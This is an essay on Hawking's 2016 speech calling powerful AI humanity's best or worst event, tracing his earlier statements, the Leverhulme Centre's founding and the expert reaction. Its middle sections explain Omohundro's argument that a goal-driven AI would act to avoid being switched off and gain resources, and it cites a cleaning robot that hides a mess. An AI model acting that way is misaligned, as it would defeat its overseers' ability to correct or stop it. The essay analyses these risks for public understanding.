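# Stephen Hawking's 2016 Cambridge speech on AI as "the best, or the worst thing" for humanity

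## Hawking's statements on AI before the speech, and the founding of the Centre

On 19 October 2016 the physicist Stephen Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence ("the Centre"), a Cambridge research centre on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), with a speech of about 400 words. He forecast that powerful AI would prove to be the best thing that had ever happened to humanity, or else the worst. He did not define "powerful AI", but in context it means AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. He also named four dangers: autonomous weapons, new means of oppression, economic disruption and an AI whose will conflicts with ours. Hawking had warned about intelligent computers by 2001 at the latest, and he had made most of the speech's points in 2014 and 2015, often together with AI researchers.

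Hawking was a physicist, not an AI researcher. His scientific reputation rested on his work on black holes and gravitational singularities, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* noted. Fortune (2018) called him "one of the world's foremost physicists". By the time he died in March 2018, his book *A Brief History of Time* and the computer voice he used because of motor neurone disease had made him famous well beyond physics.

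Hawking's remarks on AI made news, and some scholars saw this as a problem. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, traced how prestigious people from other fields shaped the debate on AI as a threat between 2014 and 2018, and judged their knowledge of AI "questionable". Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They found that the image of AI as a threat to human existence became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014 because of experts' public statements rather than actual disasters. Galanos's criticism applies to some extent to the statements Hawking made alone, but less to the texts he signed with AI researchers, one of whom had co-written the field's standard textbook.

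### From 2001 to the 2014 article

In 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking whether intelligent robots or genetically engineered people were more likely successors to mankind. Several newspapers then reported that he wanted humans to change their DNA to keep ahead of machines. Angelica (2001) published his original words in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had said that a change to human genes takes about 18 years to show its effect, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, so he saw "a real danger" that computers would become intelligent and take over. He considered genetic engineering too slow to be the urgent remedy and wanted direct connections between computers and the brain.

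That October he gave Roger Highfield the same answer, almost word for word, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001). His illness made spontaneous answers difficult, and he tended to reuse sentences he had already composed. This habit recurs in the sources of the 2016 speech.

In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition goes back to *Existential Risks*, in which the philosopher Bostrom excluded even a world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime, since humanity could recover from either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves pointed out that extinction alone would not work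 as a definition, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and the catastrophe is dying out early. Hawking joined CSER's advisory board in 2013, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*.

Two other members of that board and one outsider became his co-authors. Stuart Russell, the textbook author mentioned above, was a computer scientist at Berkeley. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The four wrote their newspaper article ("the 2014 article") in response to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp about a machine of superhuman intelligence. The Huffington Post ran a version in April 2014. The Independent published the British version, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May and named only Hawking in the headline.

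The four authors warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. The end of war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list.
- No physical law prevents particles from being arranged so that they compute better than a human brain does.
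- A machine with superhuman intelligence could improve its own design again and again. The mathematician Irving Good had described this in 1965, and the usual name for it is an intelligence explosion: rapid growth in machine intelligence as AI systems design ever better AI systems.
- The result could outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, out-manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people cannot even understand.

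The last item describes a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The physics in the second step shows only that a superintelligence is possible. Hawking and his co-authors did not say how likely it is or how soon it might arrive, and they wrote that humanity was "potentially" facing the best or worst thing ever to happen to it.

They also sorted the dangers by time, placing autonomous weapons in the near term and an economy with both "great wealth and great dislocation" in the medium term. They wrote in The Independent that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. Laws, treaties and taxes are the natural remedies if the trouble is that the wrong people control AI. But if nobody can control it, it hardly matters who owns it, and the remedy has to include technical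 research done before the machine exists.

They therefore complained that "little serious research" was going on outside four non-profit institutes, including CSER and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would not just reply that we'd leave the lights on, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. Three of the co-authors advised CSER and Tegmark had co-founded FLI, so they were hardly neutral, but AI researchers soon conceded much the same point about the lack of research.

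### The BBC interview and the open letters

Hawking was blunter on 2 December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was speaking at the launch of a new communication system that Intel had built for him, with word prediction by the British firm Swiftkey. The interviewer explained in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he asked about AI because of Swiftkey's work in machine learning. Hawking granted that the primitive AI of the day was very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people, because it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate while slow biological evolution held humans back. He repeated his 2001 comparison of 18 years with 18 months to the Financial Times, which reported it in *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*.

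This argument explains why machines might overtake people, but not why they would destroy them. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, came close to making this point in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, where he said we cannot know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us. Swiftkey's co-founder, Ben Medlock, welcomed the warning but doubted the timing, and advised taking talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". But the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs within the century, though they thought the date very hard to predict.

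A month later, in January 2015, Hawking signed a much milder document, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It came out of a private conference that FLI and CSER had held in Puerto Rico. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, and they wrote of "pitfalls", not extinction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) later published the accompanying list of research topics under the same title.

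More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and the president of the main American AI association. The full list also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in machine learning. The signatories agreed that AI research had so far dealt largely with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". This was a politer version of the complaint in the 2014 article, now made by people within the field.

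The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* of July 2015 asked for something much more definite. It defined autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". This would include an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose human pilot chooses every target. The signatories argued that such weapons were feasible within years, not decades. Unlike nuclear arms, the weapons need no costly or rare materials, so if one major military power pushed ahead, others would follow and the weapons would become cheap and common. They would then reach the black market, where terrorists and dictators who want tighter control of their populations could get them.

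The signatories acknowledged that machines might spare soldiers' lives, but argued that wars with fewer casualties are easier to start. They wanted to ban only offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, not all military AI. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, reported 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

In May 2015, between the two letters, Hawking spoke at a Google conference near London and, unusually for him, gave a timeframe. Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015) quoted him as saying that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years", and that by then people would need to make sure the computers had "goals aligned with ours". The remark about goals begins to fill a gap left by the BBC interview, suggesting that what happens after machines overtake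 us depends on their goals.

### The Reddit answers of October 2015

Hawking developed this most fully in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Users posted and voted on questions from 27 July 2015, Hawking chose which to answer, and the moderators posted his replies on 8 October. Tegmark (2015) collected the replies on AI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*.

A teacher of AI told Hawking that students kept raising the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, whereas the teacher thought the real danger was ordinary software behaving unpredictably in unusual cases. Such software has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote. Hawking largely agreed, and said that the media often misrepresented him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals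 differed from theirs. He compared this to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project, who could flood an anthill in the valley without hating ants, because the engineer is far more powerful than the ants and the plan takes no account of them.

A biologist asked Hawking why an AI's plans would conflict with ours. The biologist argued that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection made them that way, but nobody has bred an AI to reproduce or spread. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and gain resources as a step towards whatever other goals it had.

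The argument doesn't assume that the system has a survival instinct or fears death. Suppose a system has some goal, and let *p* be the chance of reaching it if the system keeps running and *q* the chance if someone switches it off. For nearly any goal that depends on the system's own work, *p* is greater than *q*. A system that chooses its actions by their effect on the goal will therefore, other things being equal, choose those that keep it running. The same comparison applies to having more energy, money or computing power. There are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to shut down, but few of the goals people would give a machine are like this. The argument involves humans because they own the resources and control the off switch.

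In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) had described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", a qualification that Hawking left out. On Omohundro's account, careless design should be expected to cause harm, but careful design might prevent it. Hawking's practical advice is consistent with this. He said researchers should aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of undirected intelligence, and should begin at once because working out how might take decades.

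He was more careful about timing than he had been in May. Asked whether he meant current systems or the distant future, he said the future, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetimes. This is barely compatible with his statement in May, since a hundred years is longer than most lifetimes. He thought the critical point would come when an AI became better than people at designing AI. An intelligence explosion might follow and end in machines whose intelligence "exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails". He wrote that whenever human-level AI came, it was "likely to be either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", where in 2014 he had said "potentially".

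One reader asked about mass unemployment. Hawking replied that if machines produce everything we need, living standards will depend on how people distribute the output. Everyone could live in "luxurious leisure" if the owners of the machines share the wealth, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome. In the terms of the 2014 article, this problem concerns who controls AI, and it would remain even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

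### The founding of the Centre

By then Cambridge had a bid under way for a research centre funded by the Leverhulme Trust. The Trust, a British research funder, had announced the scheme in December 2014, offering each centre up to £10 million over ten years. *Picking Winners* (2015), a post on the research-funding blog Fundermental, reported with some dismay that each university could make only one bid as lead applicant. Cambridge used its bid on AI. Price and CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, developed the proposal at CSER with the university's humanities research centre.

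The university announced the £10 million grant on 3 December 2015. The Centre was one of the first four funded by the Leverhulme Trust; the others were for forensic science, materials design and climate change (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Cambridge led the work with three partners. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) named the people in charge: Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The money would pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts.

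The Centre was to be separate from CSER and have a broader scope. CSER's work on AI dealt with catastrophe and superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the new centre would keep long-term safety at its core but also study nearer-term problems, such as autonomous weapons, and the opportunities AI might bring.

The University of Cambridge's announcement, *The future of intelligence*, quoted Russell and Hawking near the top to explain why this mattered. Russell had called the arrival of machines much more intelligent than humans "the biggest event in human history", a phrase from the article he and Hawking had signed in 2014. The Hawking quotation was his sentence about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, which he had posted on Reddit eight weeks earlier. He repeated the forecast ten months after the announcement, when he came to open the Centre.

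## What Hawking said on 19 October 2016

In *LCFI Launch* (2016), the Centre's transcript of the speech, Hawking starts with a joke. People spend a great deal of time studying history, which is "mostly the history of stupidity", so he welcomed a centre where they would study the future of intelligence instead. His argument then goes like this:

1. Everything civilisation has achieved is a product of human intelligence, from mastering fire to understanding the cosmos.
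2. What a computer can achieve does not differ deeply from what a biological brain can achieve.
3. So computers can, in theory, match human intelligence and exceed it.
4. AI research is progressing rapidly and attracting enormous investment, and coming decades will far outdo what it has achieved so far.
5. The potential benefits are huge, but AI will also bring dangers, and success in creating it could be the last event in the history of civilisation.
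6. So powerful AI will turn out to be the best thing that has ever happened to humanity, or else the worst.
7. We do not yet know which, so the Centre's research is crucial to the future of civilisation and of the species.

Hawking first described the benefits of AI. He said it would amplify human minds, with results that nobody can predict, and change every aspect of life. He thought people might use it to undo some of the damage that industrialisation did to the natural world, and would surely aim to eradicate disease and poverty. He then listed four dangers: powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for "the few to oppress the many", great disruption to the economy, and an AI that develops a will of its own in conflict with ours.

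Hawking was more definite about the harms than about the benefits. He said that AI would "perhaps" help people repair nature, and predicted only that they would try to end disease and poverty. But he said that AI "will" bring dangers such as weapons and oppression and "will" disrupt the economy, though only that it "could" develop a will of its own. It is probably a mistake to read much into this wording, since he was giving a short speech at a ceremony and reusing many old sentences.

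All four dangers come from AI that works well. But the AI pioneer Maggie Boden, who also spoke at the launch, said that AI has limitations "which present grave dangers given uncritical use", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. This kind of harm doesn't require powerful AI, so Hawking's forecast doesn't cover it.

### Changes since the 2014 article

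Much of the speech revises the 2014 article, and whole clauses match the version in The Independent.

| | 2014 article | 2016 speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recent landmarks | Self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, digital assistants | Self-driving cars, a computer's win at the board game Go |
| Achievements so far, beside those to come | will "probably pale" | will "surely pale" |
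| Success in creating AI | "would be the biggest event" in human history | "could be the biggest event" in the history of our civilisation |
| Hoped-for benefits | An end to war, disease and poverty | An end to disease and poverty, and some repair of the natural world |
| Misuse by people | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons, and oppression of the many by the few |
| Economy | Great wealth and great dislocation | Great disruption |
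| Danger from AI itself | An intelligence explosion and a possible loss of control | A will that conflicts with ours |

By January 2015, the list no longer included the end of war. In the open letter on research priorities, the signatories wrote only that eradicating disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", according to the Future of Life Institute. Hawking may have followed the letter. He may also have noticed that a promise of peace fits poorly with a warning about autonomous weapons, but he never explained the change.

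Hawking had not listed oppression as a separate danger before, though he had come close. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names him among the signatories of the July 2015 letter, which described autonomous weapons as ideal for "subduing populations". On Reddit he had worried about machine owners who lobby against sharing their wealth. His phrase in the speech is broader than either, because it covers any advantage that AI gives a small group, whether in force, money or surveillance.

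Dropping the intelligence explosion and the question of whether anyone can control AI in the long run matters more to the argument, because those two ideas best supported an extreme outcome, whether good or bad.

Yet his forecast of an extreme outcome became firmer. In 2014 he and his co-authors wrote that humanity was facing "potentially" the best or worst thing in history. In his Reddit answers of October 2015, which Tegmark collected, he wrote that human-level AI was "likely to be" one or the other. In the speech he said that the rise of powerful AI "will be" one or the other. The University of Cambridge (2016) had printed the sentence with "will be" the day before the launch, so the wording was planned.

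Hawking did not say what had persuaded him. The win at Go was new evidence of rapid progress, and might justify the change from "probably pale" to "surely pale". But we can learn little from it about whether the effects of powerful AI will be extremely good, extremely bad or something in between. And a few lines before the forecast, Hawking had weakened a closely related claim from "would be the biggest event" to "could be". If powerful AI is certain to be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to us, it seems it must also be one of the biggest. Most likely, he did not choose these verbs as carefully as a forecaster would.

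### Whether the conclusion follows

Hawking moves too quickly from "no deep difference" to "exceed". If brains and computers can achieve the same things, computers can match us, but it doesn't follow that they can exceed us. The 2014 article included a further premise, that physics allows arrangements of particles that compute better than a brain. The University of Cambridge gave another in its release, that machines are free of biological constraints such as limited memory and slow biochemical processing. Either premise makes it reasonable to think that machines could exceed us.

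Hawking gave no reason in the speech for his claim about brains and computers, only the words "I believe". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter published after his death in 2018, he argued that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does, and that evolution implies no qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a human's. This argument seems weak, since many small steps can add up to a large difference in ability, such as having language. When taking questions after a video talk to a Beijing conference, he instead cited computers' wins at chess and Go, and mentioned that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed with him (*霍金最新演讲*, 2017).

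Penrose, a mathematical physicist, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, answered that such a brain would still be a mechanism, so people might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Chalmers also considered the philosopher John Searle's objection that a machine could behave just like a person and still have no mind. He set this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The same reply works for Hawking, because his hopes and fears all concern what AI does.

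So the claim that computers can in theory exceed human intelligence is fairly well supported, but it doesn't show that they will. Chalmers concluded only that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples were disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Hawking's remarks about investment make disinclination look unlikely, but they don't bear on whether a nuclear war or a ban could prevent superintelligence.

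Perhaps he did not need this step. "The rise of powerful AI will be either the best, or the worst thing" can mean that *if* powerful AI arises, it will be one or the other. His Reddit version, which begins "When it eventually does occur", fits this reading. On this reading, the forecast is only about effects, and the fact that powerful AI has not arrived does not refute it.

The larger gap is that the speech doesn't rule out middling outcomes. Three of the four dangers are compatible with all the benefits. AI could cure most diseases and restore some forests while millions of people lose their jobs and a few governments use it to watch their citizens. Life would be much better for some people and much worse for others, and it would be odd to call the whole thing either the best or the worst event in history. AI researchers took such outcomes seriously at the time. In a survey conducted a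 few months before the speech for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), their median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good long-run outcome, 5% for an extremely bad one, and 25%, 20% and 10% for the three grades in between.

To exclude the middle, Hawking would have needed a premise such as this: once machines are far more intelligent than people, human control over them either holds for good or fails for good. He would also have needed to assume that lasting control brings enormous benefits to nearly everyone, and that losing control is a catastrophe. The 2014 article contained the beginnings of this argument, but each part is open to doubt:

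- Control might be partial, or people might lose it and then regain it.
- A small group might keep full control and use it to oppress everyone else, which is Hawking's own second danger.
- An AI outside human control might have little interest in humans.

Hawking himself raised the last possibility six months after the speech, when he told his Beijing audience that we cannot know whether AI will help us infinitely, destroy us, or leave us "ignored by it and side-lined". Rollo Carpenter, the creator of Cleverbot, had used almost the same words to the BBC in 2014. But Hawking repeated the best-or-worst forecast in the same talk, so either he counted being side-lined as one of the worst outcomes or he did not mean the forecast strictly. The first reading is defensible if the side-lining is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent human disempowerment as a form of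 existential catastrophe, along with extinction and irreversible collapse.

Permanence alone would not make AI the best or the worst thing for humanity, though. The philosopher William MacAskill has written about "value lock-in", in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. One of his examples, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, is a dominating AI that executes a fixed set of rules. Such an AI could make a mediocre state of affairs last as easily as a wonderful or terrible one.

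Hawking's forecast is easier to defend if we read it more modestly, as comparing powerful AI with things that have already happened to humanity rather than with the best and worst things possible. Let *b* be the value of the best thing so far (farming, perhaps, or modern medicine) and *w* the value of the worst (perhaps the Black Death). On this reading, the net value of powerful AI, counting all its good and bad effects, will be either above *b* or below *w*.

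Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) builds on the view that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best ones. If so, humanity could escape every disaster and still fall far short of the best possible future. On this reading, that is not an objection to Hawking's claim, because his wording requires only that the future be better than anything that has happened so far, and it might still be.

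On this reading, his opening premise also gives the claim some support. If intelligence produced everything civilisation has achieved, then a technology that amplifies or surpasses intelligence could well have larger effects than any earlier one. But enormous gains and losses can partly cancel out, so the total may still fall between *w* and *b*.

### A will of its own

The last danger Hawking named in the speech was an AI that develops "a will of its own". A year earlier, he had told a teacher on Reddit that the real risk was competence, not malice, and had agreed with a biologist that we should not expect designed machines to have the drives of evolved animals. The speech therefore raises the question of whether he had changed his mind.

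It depends on what he meant by "will". If he meant that a machine might become conscious and start wanting things for itself, this is close to the picture from films that the teacher was trying to correct. But he may have meant only that the AI would pursue aims its makers never intended. That fits Omohundro's argument about survival and resources, which Hawking had cited on Reddit.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* gives some support to the milder reading, because it includes both Hawking's sentence about a will of its own and his sentence about competence. This evidence is weak, since the chapter consists largely of passages from his earlier speeches and articles, and the two sentences may appear together without anyone having reconciled them.

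The choice of reading affects the case for the Centre. If an AI's aims follow from the goals people give it, researchers can study in advance which goals lead to trouble and how to design around them. If a will can simply appear, it is much less clear what they should study. Hawking's call for research makes more sense on the milder reading, which is probably the best reason to adopt it. Even so, "a will of its own" was an unfortunate phrase, given that Hawking had complained about the media misrepresenting his views.

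### What the forecast leaves open

Hawking's sentence "We do not yet know which" is compatible with a 1%, 50% or 90% chance of the worst outcome, so it does not imply that the odds are even. Similarly, a doctor waiting for a biopsy result does not know whether a lump is benign, even if 95% of such lumps are.

If we treat the possibilities as equally likely because we have no idea which will happen, the odds depend on how we list them. Hawking named two outcomes in the Cambridge speech, which would make the chance of disaster 50%. He named three in the Beijing talk, which would lower it to 33% merely because he had mentioned another possibility.

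He also said "yet", and warned that AI could be the last event in our history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". So he seems to have thought the outcome depended partly on what people did next. If so, it wasn't settled in 2016, and nobody could have known it then.

No one can score the forecast as it stands. A common way to grade a forecaster is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Hawking gave no probability for the best outcome or for the worst. He in effect gave a probability of 1 to the claim that one of the two would happen, but he set no date on which to check.

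Hawking also used his terms loosely. On Reddit his forecast was about human-level AI, in the speech it was about "powerful AI", and in the posthumous chapter it was about "super-intelligent AI". Machines might reach human level long before they reach superintelligence. He did not say who has to benefit for an outcome to be the best, or whether a terrible disaster from which humanity recovers would count as the worst. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against directly combining estimates that use different time horizons or endpoints, and Hawking did not specify a time horizon or an endpoint.

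Grace and colleagues, by contrast, asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and reported an aggregate forecast of a 50% chance within 45 years. People can check in 2061 whether this has happened, but neither outcome would show that a single 50% forecast was badly wrong.

An existential catastrophe caused by AI would confirm Hawking's forecast. So would a lasting end to most disease and poverty, if it was clearly due to AI and came without comparable harm. The strongest evidence against the forecast would be several decades in which machines matched or exceeded people at practically everything, yet the overall result was no better than modern medicine and no worse than the great wars and plagues. A period in which AI was merely useful or merely harmful would not settle the matter, because Hawking's defenders could reply that powerful AI had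 not yet arrived.

### The case for research

Hawking argued for research without relying on a probability. He reminded the audience that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and joked that he was glad "someone was listening to me". The following example, which is the author's and not Hawking's, shows why the argument can work without the odds.

Suppose the best outcome has value *B* and the worst has value *W*, and let *V* = *B* − *W*. If these are the only possible outcomes and the best has probability *p*, the expected value of the future is *pB* + (1 − *p*)*W*, which equals *W* + *pV*. If research moves one percentage point of probability from the worst outcome to the best, the expected value becomes *W* + (*p* + 0.01)*V*. The research is therefore worth 0.01*V*, whether *p* started at 20% or at 90%. If *V* is enormous, this is more than even a very expensive research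 centre costs.

Chalmers had reached a similar conclusion about the intelligence explosion. He thought even a small chance of one was reason to consider what forms it might take and whether we could influence the result.

In the example, research lowers the chance of the worst outcome by a fixed number of percentage points, which may be wrong. It might instead remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, and then its value would depend heavily on the starting odds. If the chance of the worst outcome is 50%, research lowers it by five points, but if the chance is 1%, research lowers it by only a tenth of a point and is worth a fiftieth as much.

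The economist Jones (2025) built a model of this second kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Without spending, the risk of extinction is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ)δ₀. With a starting risk of 1%, half of it removable, and Jones's other baseline assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income a year for ten years. If the starting risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Jones also found cases in which it is best to spend nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

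Both versions of the argument depend on research improving the outcome. If researchers cannot learn how to make powerful AI safe, or if its builders ignore the findings, the gain is zero however large *V* is. The gain could be negative if the research mostly helped people build powerful AI sooner. When Hawking warned about what would happen "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", he assumed that we can learn this, and he offered no evidence for it in the speech.

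## Reception and the dispute among researchers, 2016 to 2018

Maggie Boden, who spoke at the launch alongside Hawking, was much less alarmed than he was. Boden, who had worked on AI for more than 50 years, told the BBC that she had long seen the need for this debate but was not worrying about imminent extinction. She also doubted that AI was advancing very quickly. She was worried about the enthusiasm, especially in Japan, for robots that care for old and sick people. She did not expect machines to replace people in work that needs empathy. She said society would have to ask whether care by robots was dehumanising, and that the prospect scared her.

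Huw Price, who had helped found the Centre, complained of the "terminator" image of AI. Chace (2016), a writer on AI who commented on the speech for Sky News, explained why the image might do harm. Newspapers had been full of pictures of the Terminator for about a year. The pictures got people's attention but made sensible AI researchers cringe, and Chace thought some might then understate the risks or stop talking about them. If so, alarming coverage could leave the public with a worse idea of what experts think.

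Journalists reported Hawking's two-sided sentence in quite different ways:

- The NZ Herald opened with the disaster, telling readers that AI could be "the biggest disaster in humanity's history".
- Silicon UK, a technology news site, thought Hawking "seems to have mellowed his stance".
- TechRadar wrote that he "sat on the proverbial fence".
- The BBC turned the sentence into a question, "will AI kill or save humankind?", and ended by calling the care of the elderly a more urgent issue than "some future Terminator".

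The speech was milder than Hawking's 2014 BBC interview, which is probably what Silicon UK had in mind. But he had discussed benefits as well as dangers in the 2014 article too, and his forecast had become firmer since then. Hawking declined to say which outcome was more likely, but he also ruled out everything in between, which is a strong claim, so "sat on the fence" isn't quite right either. The NZ Herald and TechRadar both misquoted him as saying "We do not know which", without the "yet". This small slip removes the hint that people might find out, or might still influence the answer.

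The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* was more hostile. It criticised a "binary vision" in which technology companies can either extinguish humanity or make it immortal, arguing that this vision flatters the companies and that researchers who warn of an existential threat attract generous funding. Hawking had no AI company to promote, though he was opening a centre with a £10 million grant. The criticism gives a reason to be suspicious of the people who make such forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasts are false.

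### Three reports from the same weeks

Three groups published long reports on AI just before Hawking's speech. Their tone was calmer than his, but they disagreed with him less than that might suggest.

A panel of researchers convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published the first report in September 2016, on how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. Colyer (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030*, quoted the panel's main finding on long-term risk, that there was "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel reasoned that nobody had built machines with their own long-term goals and intent, or was likely to do so in the near future.

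Hawking could have agreed with all of this, since he had told Reddit users a year earlier that he was talking about the distant future, not current systems. But in AI100's *Overview*, the Stanford group wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". This conflicts with Hawking's claim that computers can in theory exceed human intelligence, unless the group meant only the kind of robots seen in films.

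The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October, a week before the speech. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quoted the report's statement that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the long-term risks of AI, reproduced the reasoning behind it. The officials thought that general AI, meaning AI as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. They also thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term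 capabilities and how to manage them.

MIRI called the result "very promising", presumably because of the last recommendation. Like Hawking's call for research, the White House argument avoids having to estimate the chance of disaster. But it depends on today's safety problems being similar enough to tomorrow's, and this is only partly true. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had suggested four research topics to the White House:

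- supervising a system when people can rarely give it feedback
- making sure a system has no incentive to resist interruption
- preventing a system from taking its objective too literally
- inferring what people want when they are not perfectly rational

The third problem already mattered for ordinary products. Google's research company X gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. Omohundro's argument about survival makes the second topic, resistance to interruption, the most pressing. But no system in 2016 could resist interruption in a way that threatened anyone, so a government that worked only on present risks would have had little reason to fund work on the second topic.

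In its submission to the White House, the main American AI association, whose president had signed the January 2015 open letter, said that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and complained about commentary from "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines". A group within the Association for Computing Machinery objected in its submission to the media's use of "celebrity non-experts". Neither group mentioned Hawking by name, but he fits both descriptions. The AI association also said, however, that research was "urgently needed" to make AI methods safer and more robust, which is close to what Hawking was asking for.

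President Obama took a middle position in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI also quoted. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming and figure it out. Hawking and his co-authors had used the example of approaching aliens to argue that preparations should start at once. The disagreement is partly about how much warning people will get and how long the preparation takes.

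In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) also came out on 12 October. The committee quoted the 2014 article's warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines could be "our worst mistake ever", but took no position on whether general AI was possible or when it might arrive. It thought it was too soon for sector-wide regulation but "vital" to start scrutinising the ethical, legal and social questions at once. It listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as issues to monitor, but did not include extinction.

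The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which would set principles and advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. In their evidence, CSER and three allied groups had proposed something similar, modelled on Baroness Warnock's 1980s inquiry into IVF. So people close to Hawking had some influence on the committee, even though its interim chair, Tania Mathias, wanted to lower expectations. She said in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI "has some way to go" before it resembles *Star Wars*.

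### Etzioni's survey and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the Stanford panel, tried to settle what experts believed by asking them. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the main American AI association sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers with long records of achievement. The question quoted a definition of superintelligence by Bostrom and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied (41%):

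| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| 10 to 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| Over 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

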